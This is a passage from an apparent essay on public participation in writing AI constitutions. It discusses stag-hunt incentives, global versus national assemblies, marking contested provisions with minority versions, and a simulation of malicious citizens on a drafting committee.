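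Landemore and Tang argue that companies and governments are in a stag hunt, in which each does best if all cooperate but is safer acting alone if it doubts the others. Suppose a developer gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 3 if it races ahead whatever the rival does, and nothing if it slows down alone. If *p* is its estimate of the chance that the rival will slow down, it should slow down only when 4*p* is greater than 3, which means *p* is above 75 per cent. Nobody has to be coerced if something can raise *p* far enough. They think this takes verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Evaluators who are hired by the companies and apply risk thresholds the companies set can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

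Competent and neutral inspectors might provide assurance without a cross-section of humanity. The better argument for an assembly is that it would let people from many countries hear one another's reasons about something that affects them all. A Brazilian and a Dane could question each other, which they could not do as users of the same chatbot. Everyone else would learn of the exchange only through a report. The members could explain their conclusions to the rest of the world, which would not have chosen them and could not vote them out.

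Rivals may find it easier to trust an assembly that answers to no government, but such an assembly cannot pass laws, so its conclusions bind no one until a developer or a state adopts them. A global assembly would include the foreigners whom Abiri's national process excludes, but it would lack that process's power to bind. Abiri doubts that many countries would recognise a single global settlement, and suggests that national or municipal bodies write basic rules for widely used models, to which each place would add its own.

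### Marking what people still dispute

A process of any size can hide its disagreements, as the 2023 experiment did. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark propose keeping them in the text. Their proposal is for models that a country develops for its own use, with Denmark as the example. They cite Habermas's view that norms are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free and reasoned discussion. Unlike Lazar and Abiri, they therefore apply a deliberative theory directly to AI constitutions, but the theory is Habermas's, and the comparison with Gutmann and Thompson is again an inference.

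A deliberative body of citizens and developers would mark each provision as settled, underdetermined or contested. A provision is settled if discussion produces a wording that nobody seriously objects to. It is underdetermined if the body deliberately leaves the matter to whoever applies the text, for example when a model works in several countries whose laws conflict. It is contested if people still disagree in good faith after an informed discussion. For a contested provision, the constitution prints a main version and one or more minority versions, with a note of who proposed each and why. The minority versions have equal standing, and the same body drafts them all, so that nobody can weaken the losing side's text by writing it badly.

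Any participant can ask for a provision to be marked contested, but must show that the disagreement has outlasted informed discussion, is shared by a section of society rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. The body revisits contested provisions at regular reviews, when it may settle one or promote a minority version. Beltoft and colleagues compare this with the dissenting opinions of constitutional courts, which later majorities sometimes adopt. If one group's views appear as the minority version year after year, outsiders can also see that something may be wrong with the process.

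The statement about the common good and individual rights shows how much this would demand. It concerns values, and it divided the 2023 voters. But those voters had not discussed it, so nobody could know whether they would still have been divided after an informed discussion. Polis also grouped people by how they voted, and these groups may not correspond to sections of society. The body could not have marked the statement contested on this evidence. It would have had to bring people together and ask them why they disagreed.

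A contested mark doesn't settle what a model should do. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that the model might describe the range of reasonable views, follow the main version by default while letting some users switch to a minority one, or decline and refer the question to a person. The user in quarantine might get help with her form along with a sentence on why some people would want her to think of the other guests. That would respect both groups, roughly as Gutmann and Thompson's principles of accommodation recommend. Beltoft and colleagues leave the choice among these options to the people who train and deploy the model, who therefore still decide a good deal.

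The paper is much harsher about Claude's constitution. The 2023 version borrowed from outside authorities such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the 2026 version argues for its values in its own voice. The paper calls this change troubling and the result illegitimate, because it weakens the link between the model's values and its users'. Reciprocity supports only part of that verdict. Users did not write the text, but an argument they can examine is better than a citation, which gives no reason to a user who doesn't care what Apple thinks.

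If citizens can propose rules, some may propose bad ones. Beltoft and colleagues tested this risk in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half citizens drawn by lot. In each of 100 rounds, citizens proposed 20 provisions, and the program secretly labelled each one harmful or harmless. Honest committee members judged a provision's harmfulness correctly 85 per cent of the time. Malicious members voted for harmful provisions 95 per cent of the time. A proposal needed the votes of half the committee to pass.

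The researchers counted a run as a success if at least 90 per cent of the constitution's provisions were harmless. When malicious citizens tried to slip in harmful provisions, at least 95 per cent of runs succeeded until more than 55 per cent of citizens were malicious. When they flooded the committee with false claims that provisions were contested, that threshold was 80 per cent. These results may make the process look slightly better than it is. With 60 per cent of citizens malicious and trying to slip in harmful provisions, the typical run ended with 98 per cent harmless provisions, but more than a quarter of runs failed.

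The reason for the limit is easy to work out. If *m* of the 50 members are malicious, the expected number of votes for a harmful provision is

0.95*m* + 0.15(50 − *m*) = 7.5 + 0.8*m*

This reaches the required 25 when *m* is about 22. Malicious members need fewer than half the seats because honest members sometimes vote for a harmful provision by mistake. Giving developers more seats keeps *m* below that number, since Beltoft and colleagues assume that every developer is honest. The table shows the results when at least three quarters of citizens are malicious and mix the two tactics.

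| Developers' share of seats | Citizens' share of seats | Harmless provisions in the typical run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 25% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the lower rows gain safety by reducing citizens' power. The result also depends on the assumption about developers, and Carlsmith names AI companies as an especially likely place for power to concentrate. By the same arithmetic, if malicious developers held half the seats, a harmful provision would get an expected 27.5 votes and a harmless one only 22.5, even if every citizen on the committee were honest.

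The simulation also leaves out the exchange of reasons, so no one in it persuades anyone. Each provision is either harmful or harmless, and members detect this with varying reliability, whereas people mark a provision as contested because they cannot agree whether it is harmful. The committee struggled even without malicious citizens. It could deal with 20 items a round, which the new proposals alone would fill, and on average only 77 per cent of harmless proposals made it into the constitution.

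Beltoft and colleagues also worry about "participation washing", in which the committee invites proposals from citizens and then ignores them. They borrow a scale from the planning theorist Sherry Arnstein, who distinguished consulting people from giving them power, and acknowledge that citizens' suggestions alone would count as consultation, which Arnstein called tokenism. Only the committee would have authority. If developers hold half its seats and vote together, they can admit a provision without any citizen's support, and if they hold three quarters, citizens cannot admit one without a developer's vote.
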